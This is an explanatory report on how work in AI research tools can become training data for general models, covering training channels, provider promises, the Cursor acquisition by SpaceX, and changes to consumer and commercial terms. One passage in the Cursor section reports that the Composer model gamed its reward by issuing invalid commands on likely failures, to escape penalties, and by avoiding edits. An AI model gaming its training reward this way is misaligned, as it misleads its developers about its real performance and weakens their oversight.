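# Keeping data from AI research tools out of general model training: contracts, technical barriers and audits

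## How work in a research tool can become training data

People who use AI systems for research enter questions, unpublished drafts, code and data, and then correct the outputs. All of this reaches the company that runs the tool. *Usage data* is everything a tool receives or records while someone works with it, including prompts, files, outputs, edits, ratings and activity logs. A company can use this data to train its next *general model*, a broad-purpose model like those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, rather than one built for a single task or field. Many users would rather it didn't, some because they have confidential work to protect and others because they want help with their research without helping to advance general AI. Providers and institutions have tried to keep usage data out of training with contracts, technical barriers and audits. Whether any of these works depends first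 on how the data could enter training.

### How a developer makes a general model

In pretraining, the first stage, a model learns to predict the next word or word fragment (a *token*) in an enormous corpus of text and code. Training improves these predictions by adjusting the model's parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its output. The resulting model can continue any text but is not yet a good assistant. In fine-tuning, the developer trains it further on a far smaller set of examples of the behaviour it wants, such as a request followed by a good answer. In reinforcement learning, the model makes its own attempts at a task, and training makes the higher-scoring attempts more likely. A program may score the attempts by checking the answers. Where no program can do that, developers often use a *reward model*, a second model that predicts which answers people would prefer.

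Usage data can enter at every stage. It can also steer the developer's staff, who decide what the stages will contain.

### One script, five channels

Suppose a biologist has a script that merges a table of cell counts with a table of sample labels and then compares treated with untreated cells. The results look wrong, so she pastes the script into an assistant with a few rows of data and a description of the experiment. The first suggestion runs but drops every sample that lacks a label, including her controls, so she rejects it and says why. The second keeps the controls but fills the missing counts with zeros, which would bias the comparison, so she rejects that too. The third passes the tests she had written for the script, and she accepts it. This exchange takes perhaps ten minutes, and it can improve a later model through five *training channels*.

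The most obvious source of training data is the text that users enter and the tool's replies. An AI developer can add a user's scripts and descriptions to a training corpus, and a request followed by the tool's answer is a ready-made fine-tuning example. GitHub, the code-hosting company owned by Microsoft, lists the data it may use for training from individual users of Copilot, its coding assistant. The list includes outputs they accept or modify, the code around the cursor, comments, file names and the structure of the project. GitHub excludes private code "at rest", meaning code in storage, but it may use code from the same private project that Copilot processes while the owner is working, unless the owner opts out.

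Then there is her preference between answers. Two rejections and an acceptance give two comparisons, third over first and third over second. Reward models usually learn from such pairs through the Bradley–Terry model, in which the probability that a person prefers answer A to answer B is σ(r(A) − r(B)). Here r is the score the reward model gives an answer, and σ is a function that turns any difference into a number between 0 and 1. Training adjusts r until the choices people actually made come out as probable. Developers have mostly paid annotators for these choices, but a user need not press any button to supply one. Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, use the next message in the conversation. They give the model the same request again with the user's later complaint attached, and for each token of the original answer they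 compute

log p(token | conversation, complaint) − log p(token | conversation).

Training lowers the probability of tokens that look less likely after the user's reply is taken into account. In the biologist's case, the reply "you've lost my controls" should make the model less likely to write the line of code that lost them.

Her broken script and her tests also make up a task with a checkable result. The developer can discard her answer and keep the problem and the tests, then let a model attempt the repair a thousand times and reward the attempts that pass. *Learning through Discernment* (Kongsilp, 2026) notes that developers have long trained models on their own attempts, keeping only those a checker accepts. OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance* mentions a separate control, for its coding agent Codex, over training on "full environments". Changing the ordinary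 ChatGPT training setting does not affect this control.

Through the fourth channel, her session can shape a later model without anyone training on her data. An employee reads the session, or a summary of many like it, and notices that the assistant mishandles unmatched samples. The team writes an evaluation for that fault, pays contractors for five hundred table-merging problems, and trains on those. The next model merges tables properly, and a search of its training data would find none of hers. OpenAI describes a similar use of data that business customers choose to share, saying it uses the data to identify usage patterns, measure model quality and "inform future evaluation and training".

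The last category is *metadata*, which records the times and volumes of use, the features used and the applications connected, but not the content. If thousands of people upload count tables and give up after the second suggestion, the provider can see from the logs where its next model should improve, without opening a single conversation.

### Why keep research help and general training apart

The familiar reason for keeping research tool data out of general model training is confidentiality, which would apply to any outside contractor. The other reason is the pace of AI: some people want AI to speed up research, including safety research, without hastening the arrival of more capable general models. This draws on the idea of differential technology development, which Jonas Sandbrink and co-authors set out in 2022. They argued that because the order in which technologies arrive affects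 how dangerous they are, people should try to bring forward those that reduce risk and delay those that increase it.

In Forethought's *AI Tools for Existential Security*, Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt argue that even a small speed-up could be crucial if it changed whether a risk-reducing capability arrives before a risk-generating one. One capability they suggest speeding up is automated research on alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what people intend. They suggest work on data as one way to do this. In Forethought's *Appendices to AI Tools for Existential Security*, they describe curating high-quality datasets as a more general kind of help than building software around one particular model, because it depends less on how today's models work.

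The biologist's session illustrates a difficulty with this, because data that is good for training a risk-reducing tool is often good for training a general model too. If the tool runs on the systems of a *frontier developer* (a company that trains the most capable general models) and the five channels are open, the data speeds up work on both, and the order in which they arrive may not change. Separation would limit the speed-up to the risk-reducing tool.

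In a forum reply that appears alongside *My notes for managees at Ought*, Andreas Stuhlmüller of Ought, the organisation that first built the research assistant Elicit, granted that Elicit might make a "non-zero contribution" to machine-learning capabilities. He still expected it to lower existential risk overall, because it would cause more and better thinking about that risk and move the field towards systems that are easier to align. The balance between those benefits and the added capabilities can get worse. In *What's going on in AI?*, the company Elicit treats slowing AI down and using early AI to prepare as partly interchangeable, because the more AI helps with planning and coordination relative to the risk it adds, the more the effect resembles a slowdown. By that reasoning, usage data that leaks into general training counts against the tool to the extent that it improves the next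 model.

The value of usage data depends on how much they add to the data developers can already buy. Training on the biologist's script may improve the next model very little, because frontier developers can pay experts to write problems and rank answers, and can generate synthetic tasks in bulk. A contractor could have written a similar script. GitHub built its first Copilot models from public data and hand-crafted samples. *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (Jin, Xu and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Meta, also gives this view some support, describing the later stages of training as depending primarily on material that experts annotate outside natural conversation. But the paper criticises this dependence, because annotated data grow with the labelling budget, whereas usage data grow with use.

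### How much does usage data add?

The published experiments show mostly modest gains. Kleine Buening and colleagues trained four small models on 14,000 real conversations. Qwen3-8B, an open model with eight billion parameters, rose from 49.3 to 51.9 on AlpacaEval 2.0, a benchmark in which a judging model compares answers, and from 83.9 to 85.0 on a test of following instructions. The four-billion-parameter Qwen3 model gained more on AlpacaEval (37.9 to 46.1) but lost about a point on hard mathematics and coding prompts. The conversations were with GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4, so usage data from one company's product improved other organisations' models.

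Jin and colleagues report a much larger jump, from 20.9 to 77.9 on AlpacaEval, for an eight-billion-parameter Llama model. Knowledge of each user's history accounted for less than a point of the gain, since a control trained on the same prompts with a generic reward model reached 77.0. The control still relied on usage data, because it kept the prompts. Jin and colleagues also found the raw signal very noisy. Training on rewrites guided by users' complaints raised scores in their user-based evaluation by 2.5 points without quality filtering and by 23.4 with it.

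The noise arises because people seldom say explicitly what they think of an answer. In *WildReward*, Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026) found that about 82% of follow-up messages conveyed no explicit judgement of the previous answer, and only 1% were positive. They sorted and cleaned what remained into 186,000 examples and trained a reward model on them without any annotated pairs. It beat much larger conventional reward models on the hardest part of one benchmark but trailed most of them on another. For a fixed amount of data, drawing on more users produced a better reward model. Jin and colleagues saw the same pattern when they compared 1,268 users with ten. One person's data may well be negligible, but a popular tool can draw on a breadth of users that annotators cannot easily match.

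Synthetic data may not fully replace users' judgement. In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026) had models revise faulty answers with and without the user's complaint. On real conversations, including the complaint raised the share of problems fixed from 70% to 89% for a stronger model and from 26% to 53% for a weaker one. When only the revision made with the complaint had fixed the fault, a judging model often chose the other revision. A developer that relies on models to mark synthetic answers would presumably miss the same faults. However, the study tested only revision and did not train models on the results. A model also decided which fixes had worked, and on the real conversations it agreed only weakly with human annotators. Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025) studied model improvement in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*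 and found that the content of users' feedback helped on short questions but not on longer, more complex ones.

Kongsilp's experiments suggest that a user's reaction is a more trustworthy training signal when the user can see whether the work succeeded. In 127 simulated runs of up to a year, he fine-tuned very small models every night on the attempts that a judge had accepted. The share of failures among the accepted attempts predicted how a run would end (a rank correlation of −0.81 across 97 runs). In a customer-service benchmark whose simulated customers could not see whether the job was done, 80% of the lessons taken from their reactions came from failures for which the customer had said thank you. The biologist can see whether the work succeeded because her tests pass or fail, but someone who asks for a literature summary or a research plan often cannot.

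This weakens both sides of the argument. Elicit observes that AI is advancing fastest on tasks that are easy to verify. Contractors and synthetic generators can supply those tasks most readily, so a developer could replace the clean data from a user's passing script. An expert's judgement on an open research question, such as her opinion of an experimental design, is scarcer and harder to buy, but it is also much noisier, because users' reactions are least reliable on such questions.

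AI companies describe usage data as valuable but publish little evidence that it is. GitHub reports higher acceptance rates in several programming languages after it added data from Microsoft employees, but gives no figures. Anthropic told users in *Updates to Consumer Terms and Privacy Policy* (2025) that their data would help future Claude models improve at "coding, analysis, and reasoning". OpenAI lists "general capabilities" among the benefits. All three companies were asking for the data when they made these claims. Still, companies that risk annoying their customers to get data probably find it useful, and the coding tool Cursor has made training on its users' behaviour part of its business. The academic experiments that trained models used ones with eight billion parameters or fewer, far smaller than frontier systems. The available evidence therefore gives little support to the claim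 that usage data makes no difference, or to any particular estimate of its effect.

### Four promises that sound alike

Suppose the biologist now wants an assurance about her session. She may find one of four, and they cover different things.

A provider may promise not to store her data. In the strict form, called zero data retention, it keeps no prompts or outputs after answering, subject to listed exceptions. Companies have often tied storage to training, but a company can store data without training on it. UA.News' *Google to allow search history storage without AI training*, which relays TechCrunch, reports that people used to have to stop saving their Google search history to keep it out of AI training, and that Google is now separating the settings. It is easier to mistake a promise not to train on data for a promise not to store it. OpenAI's *Data Controls FAQ* explains that turning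 off training does not delete anyone's chats.

A promise that staff do not read her data is separate from a promise not to train on it, since a company can train on millions of conversations that no employee has opened. OpenAI's *Data usage for consumer services FAQ* lists several purposes for which authorised employees may look at consumers' content, including support, legal matters and improving models. Opting out of training removes only the last of these.

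Most people look for a no-training clause, in which the provider promises not to train on their data, but the promise can have exceptions. If the biologist has opted out at OpenAI and then clicks thumbs-down on the second suggestion, OpenAI may train on the entire conversation, including her script. Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training?* describes a similar exception for rated chats, which the company keeps for up to five years, and another for conversations flagged for safety review, which it may use to train models for its safeguards team.

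The broadest promise is that the provider will not use a customer's data *to improve its products*, which on a natural reading rules out evaluation and planning as well as training. Google's *Gemini API Additional Terms of Service* (2024) made this promise to paying customers for their prompts and responses. Other terms covered feedback and "usage details", which included token counts and measures of quality and performance. Non-paying users got no such promise, and human reviewers could read and annotate what these users typed. A later version of the terms repeats the promise to paying customers but adds that Google logs their prompts and responses for a limited period, so the promise does not prevent Google from storing their data.

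### Who can check, and for how long

A safeguard differs from a statement of good intentions partly because it is *verifiable*, meaning that someone other than the provider can check that it holds. Safeguards become harder to verify as the channels through which work reaches training data become less direct.

| Channel | Promise that would close it | Who could find a breach |
|---|---|---|
| The text itself | Not trained on | Sometimes an outsider, if the model reproduces the text |
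| Preference between answers | Not trained on | The provider, or an auditor with access to its training data |
| Task with a checkable result | Not trained on, if this covers tests and environments | The provider, or an auditor with access to its training tasks |
| Failure that staff study | Not used to improve products | The provider, from its records of who opened what |
| Metadata | Not used to improve products, if this covers metadata | The provider |

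An outsider can partly check the first row. The biologist could plant a *canary*, a unique random string, in her script and see whether a later model can complete it, or a statistician could run *membership inference*, a test of whether a given record was in the training data. Neither method helps much with the other rows. If the next model has stopped dropping unlabelled samples, that is no evidence that her complaint caused the change, because a contractor's exercise would have had the same effect. Arrangements that keep the data from ever reaching the developer are attractive because the user can check the route the data takes instead of trying to infer its use from a model's behaviour.

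A safeguard is *durable* if it survives changes of policy, ownership, law and commercial interest. That depends mostly on who can change it, how much notice they must give, and what happens to the data they already hold. GitHub's *Updates to our Privacy Statement and Terms of Service* (2026) announced on 25 March that the company would train on individual Copilot users' interaction data from 24 April unless they opted out. GitHub made this decision alone and gave thirty days' notice. People who had already refused collection for product improvement kept that setting, and organisations stayed under their separate data protection agreements. A biologist who missed the announcement would have begun contributing training data on 24 April if she used a personal plan, but not if she used her university's plan.

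Data that a company already holds is the hardest to keep out of training. Opting out at OpenAI affects only new conversations, so a user who opts out in October doesn't change what the company may do with conversations from September. If those conversations were already used in a training run, deleting the stored copies doesn't change the model.

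## Cursor: a coding tool that trains on its users' work

Cursor is an AI code editor from the American company Anysphere. Its engineers have publicly explained how they train models on users' reactions, in more detail than most companies provide. In August 2026 Anysphere was bought by SpaceX, which also develops general models, so the case also shows how a change of owner can affect a privacy setting.

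### From a keystroke to a reward

Cursor's Tab model predicts a programmer's next action and shows a suggestion, which she accepts by pressing the Tab key. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (Jain et al., 2025) reports that the model runs on every user action and handles over 400 million requests a day. Cursor trained Tab itself on users' acceptances and rejections so that it would avoid making suggestions they would probably reject. An older method is to train a second model that hides such suggestions.

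Jain gives a simplified example. Suppose Cursor wants Tab to show a suggestion only if the user is at least 25% likely to accept it. An acceptance then earns a reward of 0.75, a rejection −0.25, and showing nothing 0. If p is the chance of acceptance, the expected reward for showing the suggestion is

0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25.

A suggestion with a 40% chance of being accepted earns 0.15 on average, and one with a 10% chance loses 0.15, so the model scores better by not showing the second. Cursor's actual reward also depends on the suggestion's size and on possible further suggestions elsewhere in the code.

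Training then follows the *policy gradient*, the direction in which to adjust the model's parameters θ to raise the average reward J:

∇J(θ) = E[∇ log π(a | s, θ) · R(s, a)].

Here π(a | s, θ) is the probability that the model makes suggestion a when the code is in state s, and R is the reward. Updates make accepted suggestions more likely and rejected ones less likely. The formula holds only for suggestions from the model being updated, so Cursor has to collect new user reactions for each version. In September 2025, releasing a version and collecting the data for the next step took Cursor 1.5 to 2 hours. Tab receives an average of 25 to 33 million requests in that time, but it doesn't show a suggestion for every request, and some users exclude their data from training.

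Cursor says the resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions, with a 28% higher acceptance rate. Users therefore probably accepted about as many suggestions as before (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01) and saw fewer bad ones. The post doesn't include the data an outsider would need to recompute these figures.

In 2026 Cursor extended the method to Composer, its model for larger jobs such as editing several files and running commands. Developers usually train coding models in simulated environments. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues explain in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* that simulating the computer is much easier than simulating the person using it, so they also train on interactions with real users. In each cycle, which takes about five hours, Cursor collects billions of tokens from interactions with the current version and turns users' responses into rewards. It then adjusts the model, checks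 it for regressions and releases it.

In a comparison on live users, the trained version of Composer 1.5 responded 10.3% faster, its edits stayed in the code 2.28% more often, and users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-ups. These figures are also self-reported, without sample sizes or margins of error. The gains are modest, like most of those in the academic results, though Cursor can repeat the training cycle several times a day. The effect of usage data is hard to separate from that of the rest of the training. Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a phase of continued pretraining before large-scale reinforcement learning, and *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent*, from deeplearning.ai, lists the additional pretraining and fine-tuning data for Composer 2.5 as undisclosed.

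Composer also learned to exploit flaws in its training. Cursor at first discarded examples in which the model issued an invalid command, so Composer began issuing invalid commands on tasks it was likely to fail, which let it avoid the penalty. Later it learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it received no penalty for code it didn't write. Engineers noticed this through monitoring and changed the reward.

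### What Privacy Mode covers

Users can keep their work out of this training by turning on Privacy Mode. Cursor promises in its *Data Use & Privacy Overview* that when the mode is on, it will not train on customer data, and the outside companies whose models it offers will neither store that data nor train on it. When the mode is off, Cursor may store code, prompts and editing actions and use them to improve its features and train its models.

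The promise has exceptions. Providers may scan prompts for abuse and keep flagged ones for investigation. ConductAtlas' *Inputs Not Used for Model Training*, from a service that archives companies' terms, quotes a clause in Cursor's privacy policy that goes further by excluding inputs "flagged for security review" from the promise not to train on users' inputs. Providers must retain data for some models, though Cursor leaves these models off unless an administrator approves them. If a user lets Cursor index a codebase, the company may keep file names and *embeddings*, lists of numbers that represent the code for searching, after discarding the text.

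Privacy Mode addresses three of the five training channels, the ones that involve training on the user's content. The overview doesn't rule out staff studying failures to plan the next model, or Cursor learning from metadata. Defra's *Cursor*, guidance from the British environment department, describes a stricter legacy mode that earlier users could choose, in which Cursor stored none of their code. The June 2026 overview offers only the newer mode, which users can turn on or off.

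Organisations get more protection than individuals. According to Cursor's *Privacy and data*, the company turns Privacy Mode on by default for teams, and administrators can stop members from turning it off. Business customers also have a data processing agreement, a contract on how Cursor handles personal data. The agreement does not cover individual plans. Individuals choose their privacy setting when they sign up, and Martisiute (2026), in *Cursor AI Privacy Settings Guide*, admits accidentally allowing training. If the biologist had repaired her script in Cursor on a personal plan, the setting she chose at sign-up could have determined whether the script became training data.

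Neither kind of customer can check whether Cursor's servers apply the setting. Cursor assembles the final prompt on those servers, so every request passes through them, even when users pay a model provider directly and supply their own access key.

### The data moved before the owner changed

In February 2026, SpaceX merged with Elon Musk's AI company xAI, the developer of the Grok models. xAI became SpaceXAI in July. As Engadget's *SpaceX has officially acquired AI coding startup Cursor* reports, SpaceX announced in June that it would buy Cursor for $60 billion. It completed the purchase on 14 August.

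By then SpaceXAI and Cursor had trained a model on Cursor's usage data. In June, Fortune (2026) quoted SpaceX as saying that the two had been training a model together "for the past few months". They released it in July, and Cursor's *Introducing Grok 4.5* says its training data included "trillions of tokens of Cursor data", covering users' interactions with code and software tools. The other training data included research papers and science problems, and Cursor called Grok 4.5 the first model it had built for more than software engineering. Work in a coding tool had therefore helped train a general model through a partnership, without a takeover. Clayton Bax, writing as onyxdigital in *Four months before the deal closed, the data was already moving*, traces the arrangement to April. On his reading of SpaceX's quarterly filing, SpaceX agreed that month to supply computing power, and the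 companies agreed to improve Grok and develop new models together.

It is unclear how this fits with Cursor's earlier assurances. In its Slack app directory listing, Cursor said that with Privacy Mode off it might store limited data to improve its features, "but never for third-party training". SpaceXAI was still a separate company when it and Cursor trained Grok 4.5. Cursor could argue that it was one of the trainers, and an app listing isn't a contract. But a user who relied on the listing is unlikely to have expected to contribute to Grok.

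Bax found no disclosure of what the trillions of tokens contained, whether they included code from business customers, or whether users could opt out of the joint training. If Privacy Mode worked as promised, the data came from users who had it off, but no outsider can confirm this. Customer code could also get into the training data by accident, as Cursor's own code did. Cursor admits in its Grok 4.5 announcement that an old snapshot of its codebase was included by mistake and gave the model an advantage of unclear size on Cursor's benchmark.

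The data-transfer terms matter mainly for data Cursor already held. Penn (2026), in *Warning*, compared the two companies' privacy policies before the deal closed and concluded that business-transfer clauses in both would let xAI take over existing users' data without asking for consent. He sensibly urged individual users to delete anything confidential before then. He also predicted that xAI would use the data however Musk wished, but that doesn't follow from a transfer clause alone. Such a clause allows a company to transfer the data, but doesn't necessarily cancel the promises made to users when they supplied it. Regulators also limit how far companies can apply new terms to old data.

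### What changed for users

Cursor had revised its data-use page on 15 July, before the sale closed. A comparison by ConductAtlas (2026) shows that Cursor removed the sentences about sharing prompts with model providers, along with their footnote, which promised not to share data from accounts created before 15 October 2025 with those providers. It also added SpaceXAI to the companies whose retention policies users should read. Older users lost a written exemption, whether Cursor stopped the sharing or only stopped describing it.

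The main promise remained in place after the sale. The version dated 3 September, as quoted by ConductAtlas, still rules out training on customer data when Privacy Mode is on. Cursor says the mode works the same way for Grok 4.5 as for other models. In its announcement of the sale, Cursor (2026) wrote about computing power and cheaper models but did not mention users' data.

The promise is less clear for new products. Cursor's help page addresses whether Privacy Mode stops xAI from training on data from Grok Bot, an AI agent that Cursor helped develop. It doesn't answer yes or no, but says that Grok Bot has "its own data flows". The Information's *Cursor Staff Investigated Whether Confidential Data Reached SpaceX for AI Training* reports that engineers found a potential problem in the weeks before Grok Bot's August launch. An investigation doesn't prove that any data reached SpaceX, but if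 Cursor's own staff had to investigate, a customer would have little chance of finding out alone.

The new owner's record gives some reason for caution. TechCentral's *Starlink updates privacy policy to allow consumer data to train AI* (2026) reports that SpaceX changed the terms of its satellite internet service in January. In July a security researcher known as Cereblab found that SpaceXAI's own coding tool, Grok Build, was uploading whole code repositories to the company's cloud storage. *Илон Маск пообещал удалить все данные пользователей после скандала с утечкой кода* (2026), from the Russian outlet iXBT, reports that with a 12-gigabyte test repository, the request to the model took about 192 kilobytes, while the upload reached 5.1 gigabytes. Turning off "Improve the model" didn't stop the upload, because that switch controlled only consent to training.

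SpaceXAI stopped the uploads by changing a setting on its servers, and Musk promised to delete the data. iXBT reported no evidence of misuse and no explanation of how the company would prove it had deleted the data. Cereblab could detect the uploads by watching network traffic and planting a test key in a file, but neither method could have shown whether anyone trained on the uploaded data.

OpenAI, whose models Cursor also offered, decided not to rely on the new owner's assurances, saying it could not be confident that SpaceX would keep to OpenAI's terms and citing earlier breaches by Musk's companies. In *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* (2026), published on 28 August, it announced that it intended to end Cursor's access, proposed 12 November as the shutoff date, and ruled out supplying future models in the meantime. OpenAI also competes with SpaceXAI, so distrust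 may not have been its only motive. According to IDC's *OpenAI’s Cursor Withdrawal Heats Up the Battle for Agentic Coding* (2026), developers can continue to use supported OpenAI models in Cursor with their own access keys. Cursor's zero-data-retention agreements don't cover those requests, so a researcher who uses her own key depends on her own arrangement with OpenAI. Her prompts still pass through Cursor's servers.

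OpenAI could act because its contract let it cancel within a limited time after a change of control. A research institution could ask for a similar clause and require that its data be deleted before any transfer. An individual user can only delete her data and leave, which doesn't undo any training of Grok 4.5 already done on it.

### From code to other research

Much research involves writing code, and the Cursor case applies directly to that work. It is less certain that a tool for summarising papers or planning experiments would yield equally useful data, because those tasks lack the automatic checks available for code.

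Cursor's users, however, provide human reactions rather than automatic checks. Jackson and colleagues value live use because simulations lack these reactions. In Jain's example, the reward depends on whether the user accepts a suggestion, not on whether the code works. A literature tool could record the same kind of reaction when a researcher keeps a paragraph, rewrites it or complains.

These reactions would probably be less reliable, as Kongsilp's experiments suggest. A programmer often finds and removes a bad edit within hours, and Cursor's measure of persistent edits reflects that, whereas a researcher may keep a plausible but wrong summary for months. Cheating would also be harder to detect. Cursor could see Composer avoiding risky edits because the number of edits fell, but an assistant that learned to write vague summaries nobody objects to might show no such change.

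Research tools also have fewer requests to learn from. If 10,000 researchers each made 20 requests a day, they would take about four months to make the 25 million that Tab receives in an hour and a half. This comparison exaggerates the gap, because a long answer contains more information than a code suggestion. Still, Jackson and colleagues found that even Composer's training signal was noisy enough to require large batches. They expect feedback to become rarer but clearer as agents take on longer tasks and users judge a finished result. That kind of feedback would suit research better.

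Cursor also trained Grok 4.5 on work beyond coding without waiting for users' reactions. Engineers specified difficult problems and a way to verify the solutions, and groups of AI agents built the training environments. This works only where someone can say in advance what counts as a solution. Cursor's *Introducing Grok 4.7* reports that this later joint model scored 19.6% on a benchmark of legal work, compared with 15.8% for Grok 4.6, and 56.7% on clinical reasoning, compared with 48.5%. But Grok 4.7 also had a larger base model and a longer training run, so the gains don't show that usage data from coding improved its legal or medical work.

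## No-training terms and how they have changed

Cursor turns Privacy Mode on for teams and lets individuals choose. The large AI developers divide their customers in much the same way. *Consumer terms* cover people who sign up on their own, including paying subscribers. *Commercial terms* cover organisations and anyone who builds a product on the developer's models through its API, the interface that lets one program send requests to another. The developer can usually train on a user's work under consumer terms until the user objects, but under commercial terms it usually needs the customer's agreement first. A researcher who pastes a manuscript into both her personal account and her university account has therefore submitted it under opposite defaults, even if the two assistants look identical.

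### The operative words

OpenAI tells people who use ChatGPT and Codex as individuals that it "may use your content to train our models" unless they opt out. It promises business and API customers that "By default, we do not train on any inputs or outputs", and it used almost the same words in March 2026. OpenAI's *Business data privacy, security, and compliance* extends this default to its versions for universities, teachers and healthcare, and applies it to "training or improving our models". Organisations can opt in to sharing their data.

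Under Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service*, "Anthropic may not train models on Customer Content from Services." Customer content means whatever a customer or its users submit and whatever the model returns. A customer can waive this prohibition by turning on "Development Partner Mode", which allows Anthropic to train on its data under the *Service Specific Terms*. Those terms take precedence if the two documents conflict. In practice, a prohibition that the customer can waive is close to OpenAI's default. For individuals, the terms that ConductAtlas quotes allow training "unless you opt out of training through your account settings".

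In its Gemini API terms, Google promises only paying customers that it won't use their data to improve its products. A lab that builds its own literature tool on free access could get that promise by starting to pay.

Anthropic's commercial terms may also restrict uses other than training. They make customer content confidential information, which Anthropic may use only to exercise its rights and perform its obligations under the agreement. On a natural reading, Anthropic's staff couldn't study a lab's sessions to plan the next general model, which would close the fourth training channel. The metadata channel stays open because customer content includes only inputs and outputs. Anthropic may also use any feedback a customer gives it.

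### Which terms cover which research tools

Prism, OpenAI's workspace for writing scientific papers, is a consumer product. OpenAI launched it in January 2026, free to anyone with a personal ChatGPT account, and promised versions for organisations later (*Introducing Prism*, 2026). The model works inside the manuscript, with access to its equations, references and structure, so the usage data include unpublished papers and their authors' revisions.

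In *Troubleshooting and Getting Help in Prism*, OpenAI answers the question "Do you train on my data?" by saying that users have "full control", without mentioning that training on ChatGPT content is on by default. Prism doesn't offer zero data retention, and OpenAI keeps logs for a period "to improve the product". Users have asked for a mode in which OpenAI neither stores nor reviews their text, but OpenAI has set no date for one. Even if users opt out of training, OpenAI can therefore still learn from logs and from failures that its staff study. OpenAI advises users of its consumer services not to enter sensitive information that they "would not want reviewed or used", which for many researchers would include an unpublished paper.

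Because Prism is restricted to personal accounts, a lab that already pays for commercial terms can't use Prism under those terms. OpenAI also excludes anyone who belongs, or has ever belonged, to a ChatGPT Business or Enterprise workspace. The restriction complicates shared manuscripts too, because Prism allows unlimited collaborators and OpenAI doesn't explain in its guide whose training setting applies. If each author's setting covers only that author's requests, one co-author who never opened the settings page could expose the whole draft to training.

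Prism's future is also uncertain. In April 2026, WIRED's *OpenAI Executive Kevin Weil Is Leaving the Company* reported that OpenAI was closing Prism and planned to move its capabilities into the Codex desktop app, though OpenAI was still offering it on its *Prism* page in July. Researchers who move to Codex for Prism's features will have to check the separate Codex setting for training on full environments. According to Quartz (2026), OpenAI described the reorganisation as folding its science team's work into the groups responsible for model development, product and infrastructure. This reduced the distance that some researchers had hoped for between a scientific tool and the development of general models.

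Anthropic's offer to scientists has stronger terms, although it can also be free. In August 2026, the company announced 10,000 seats for academic and non-profit researchers (*Expanding support for scientists*). Standard seats are free for a year, and premium seats cost $15 a month. The offer's legal terms (*Claude Team plan for scientists*, 2026) place it under Anthropic's commercial terms, so the prohibition on training also applies to free seats.

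Anthropic's help page for the offer, *Claude Team plan for scientists*, lists two exceptions. If users explicitly opt in or submit feedback, Anthropic may use those conversations to improve its "models or products". The University of Rhode Island mentioned neither exception when it told its researchers that, according to Anthropic, data from the offer would not be used for training.

The price lasts only twelve months, after which Anthropic charges its current rate. It may also deactivate a group's account after 90 days without use. If a lab lets the plan lapse and its members return to personal accounts, they move from terms that prohibit training to terms that allow it unless they opt out, even if neither agreement has changed.

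Google's training terms have differed between its research assistants. In 2025 it could use conversations in the personal version of the Gemini app, including those with the report-writing feature Deep Research, to improve its models unless users turned off an activity setting. Google promised not to train on documents that users uploaded to NotebookLM, which answers questions about them, though human reviewers could look at material connected with feedback from personal accounts. Universities with Google's Workspace for Education had a no-training promise for both tools. Google supplied both the tools and the models, so there was no outside model supplier to bind by contract.

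Elicit relies on other companies' models, so a researcher who uses it needs one promise from Elicit about its own training and another that covers the model supplier. If Elicit sends her question to Claude through the API, Anthropic's commercial terms bar it from training on the question, because they cover submissions from a customer's users as well as from the customer. OpenAI's no-training default for API customers likewise covers inputs to tools built on its models.

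However, the supplier has made its promise to Elicit, not to the researcher. In *API and data retention*, Anthropic promises never to train on stored data without "express permission", but the toolmaker is the customer who can give that permission. A toolmaker could let Anthropic train on questions from the tool's users by turning on Development Partner Mode. A careful university would therefore ask the toolmaker to promise in their contract that it will neither train on the data nor let any supplier do so.

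### Anthropic's reversal in 2025

Anthropic used to differ from its competitors by not training on individuals' chats, as heise online's *Opt-out required* observed. An earlier version of Anthropic's *Privacy Policy* said "We will not use your Inputs or Outputs to train our models, unless" the conversation was flagged for safety review, the user had reported the material, or the user had opted in.

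On 28 August 2025 Anthropic announced that it would begin training on chats and coding sessions from its Free, Pro and Max plans unless users opted out. Existing users at first had until 28 September to decide, according to the law firm Goldfarb's client note, *Updates to Anthropic’s Claude AI Terms and Privacy Policy* (2025). Anthropic later extended the deadline to 8 October. Commercial, education and API customers kept their existing terms.

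Anthropic presented the change as "giving users the choice", but users could already opt in. Wheeler (2025) describes the change as a move from opt-in to opt-out in *Claude.ai switches to opt-out consent model for personal data usage*, an analysis for the Open Terms Archive, which tracks changes to companies' terms.

*Anthropic’s Claude to Begin AI Training on User Chats by Default*, a notice from the Indian accountancy body ICAI, describes an Anthropic pop-up with a prominent "Accept" button and a smaller training switch already set to "On". Users who clicked "Accept" without reading would have agreed to training. Ignoring the pop-up would not have counted as agreement, because after the deadline Anthropic required users to make a selection before they could continue.

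Old conversations stayed out of training unless the user resumed them. If the biologist had discussed her experiment with Claude in June and asked another question in the same chat in November, the new terms would have applied to that chat. A user can delete a conversation to keep it out of future training, and according to Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?*, Anthropic removes it from back-end storage within 30 days. But as ICAI points out, users can't withdraw data that Anthropic has already used.

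Users who allowed training also agreed to let Anthropic extend retention from 30 days to five years, which the company said would support model development and safety work. Anthropic kept the 30-day period for users who refused training. The longer a company keeps a conversation, the more chances there are for a court, a new owner or a later policy to affect it.

The exceptions for rated and flagged chats still apply to users who refuse training. The consumer terms that ConductAtlas quotes include efforts to "advance our safety research" among the purposes for flagged material. This is broader than Anthropic's help centre description, which mentions training models for its safeguards team. People who study pathogens, cyberattacks or dangerous AI behaviour seem more likely than most to trigger a safety review, so the exception for flagged chats could affect the researchers who most want their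 work kept out of training.

Anthropic's main reasons were that the data would improve its models' abilities and make its detection of harmful content more accurate. Wheeler records that it also claimed a "legitimate interest", a legal ground for processing personal data, in ensuring that AI has a positive effect on society. Anthropic combined safety work and general training in one setting, so a user who valued the first but objected to the second could not choose between them. Wheeler also notes a wider concern about whether people have real control when companies train by default. The notice period and the exclusion of dormant chats partly address this concern, but a user who leaves a switch already set to "On" has not necessarily made a deliberate choice.

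### GitHub's reversal in 2026

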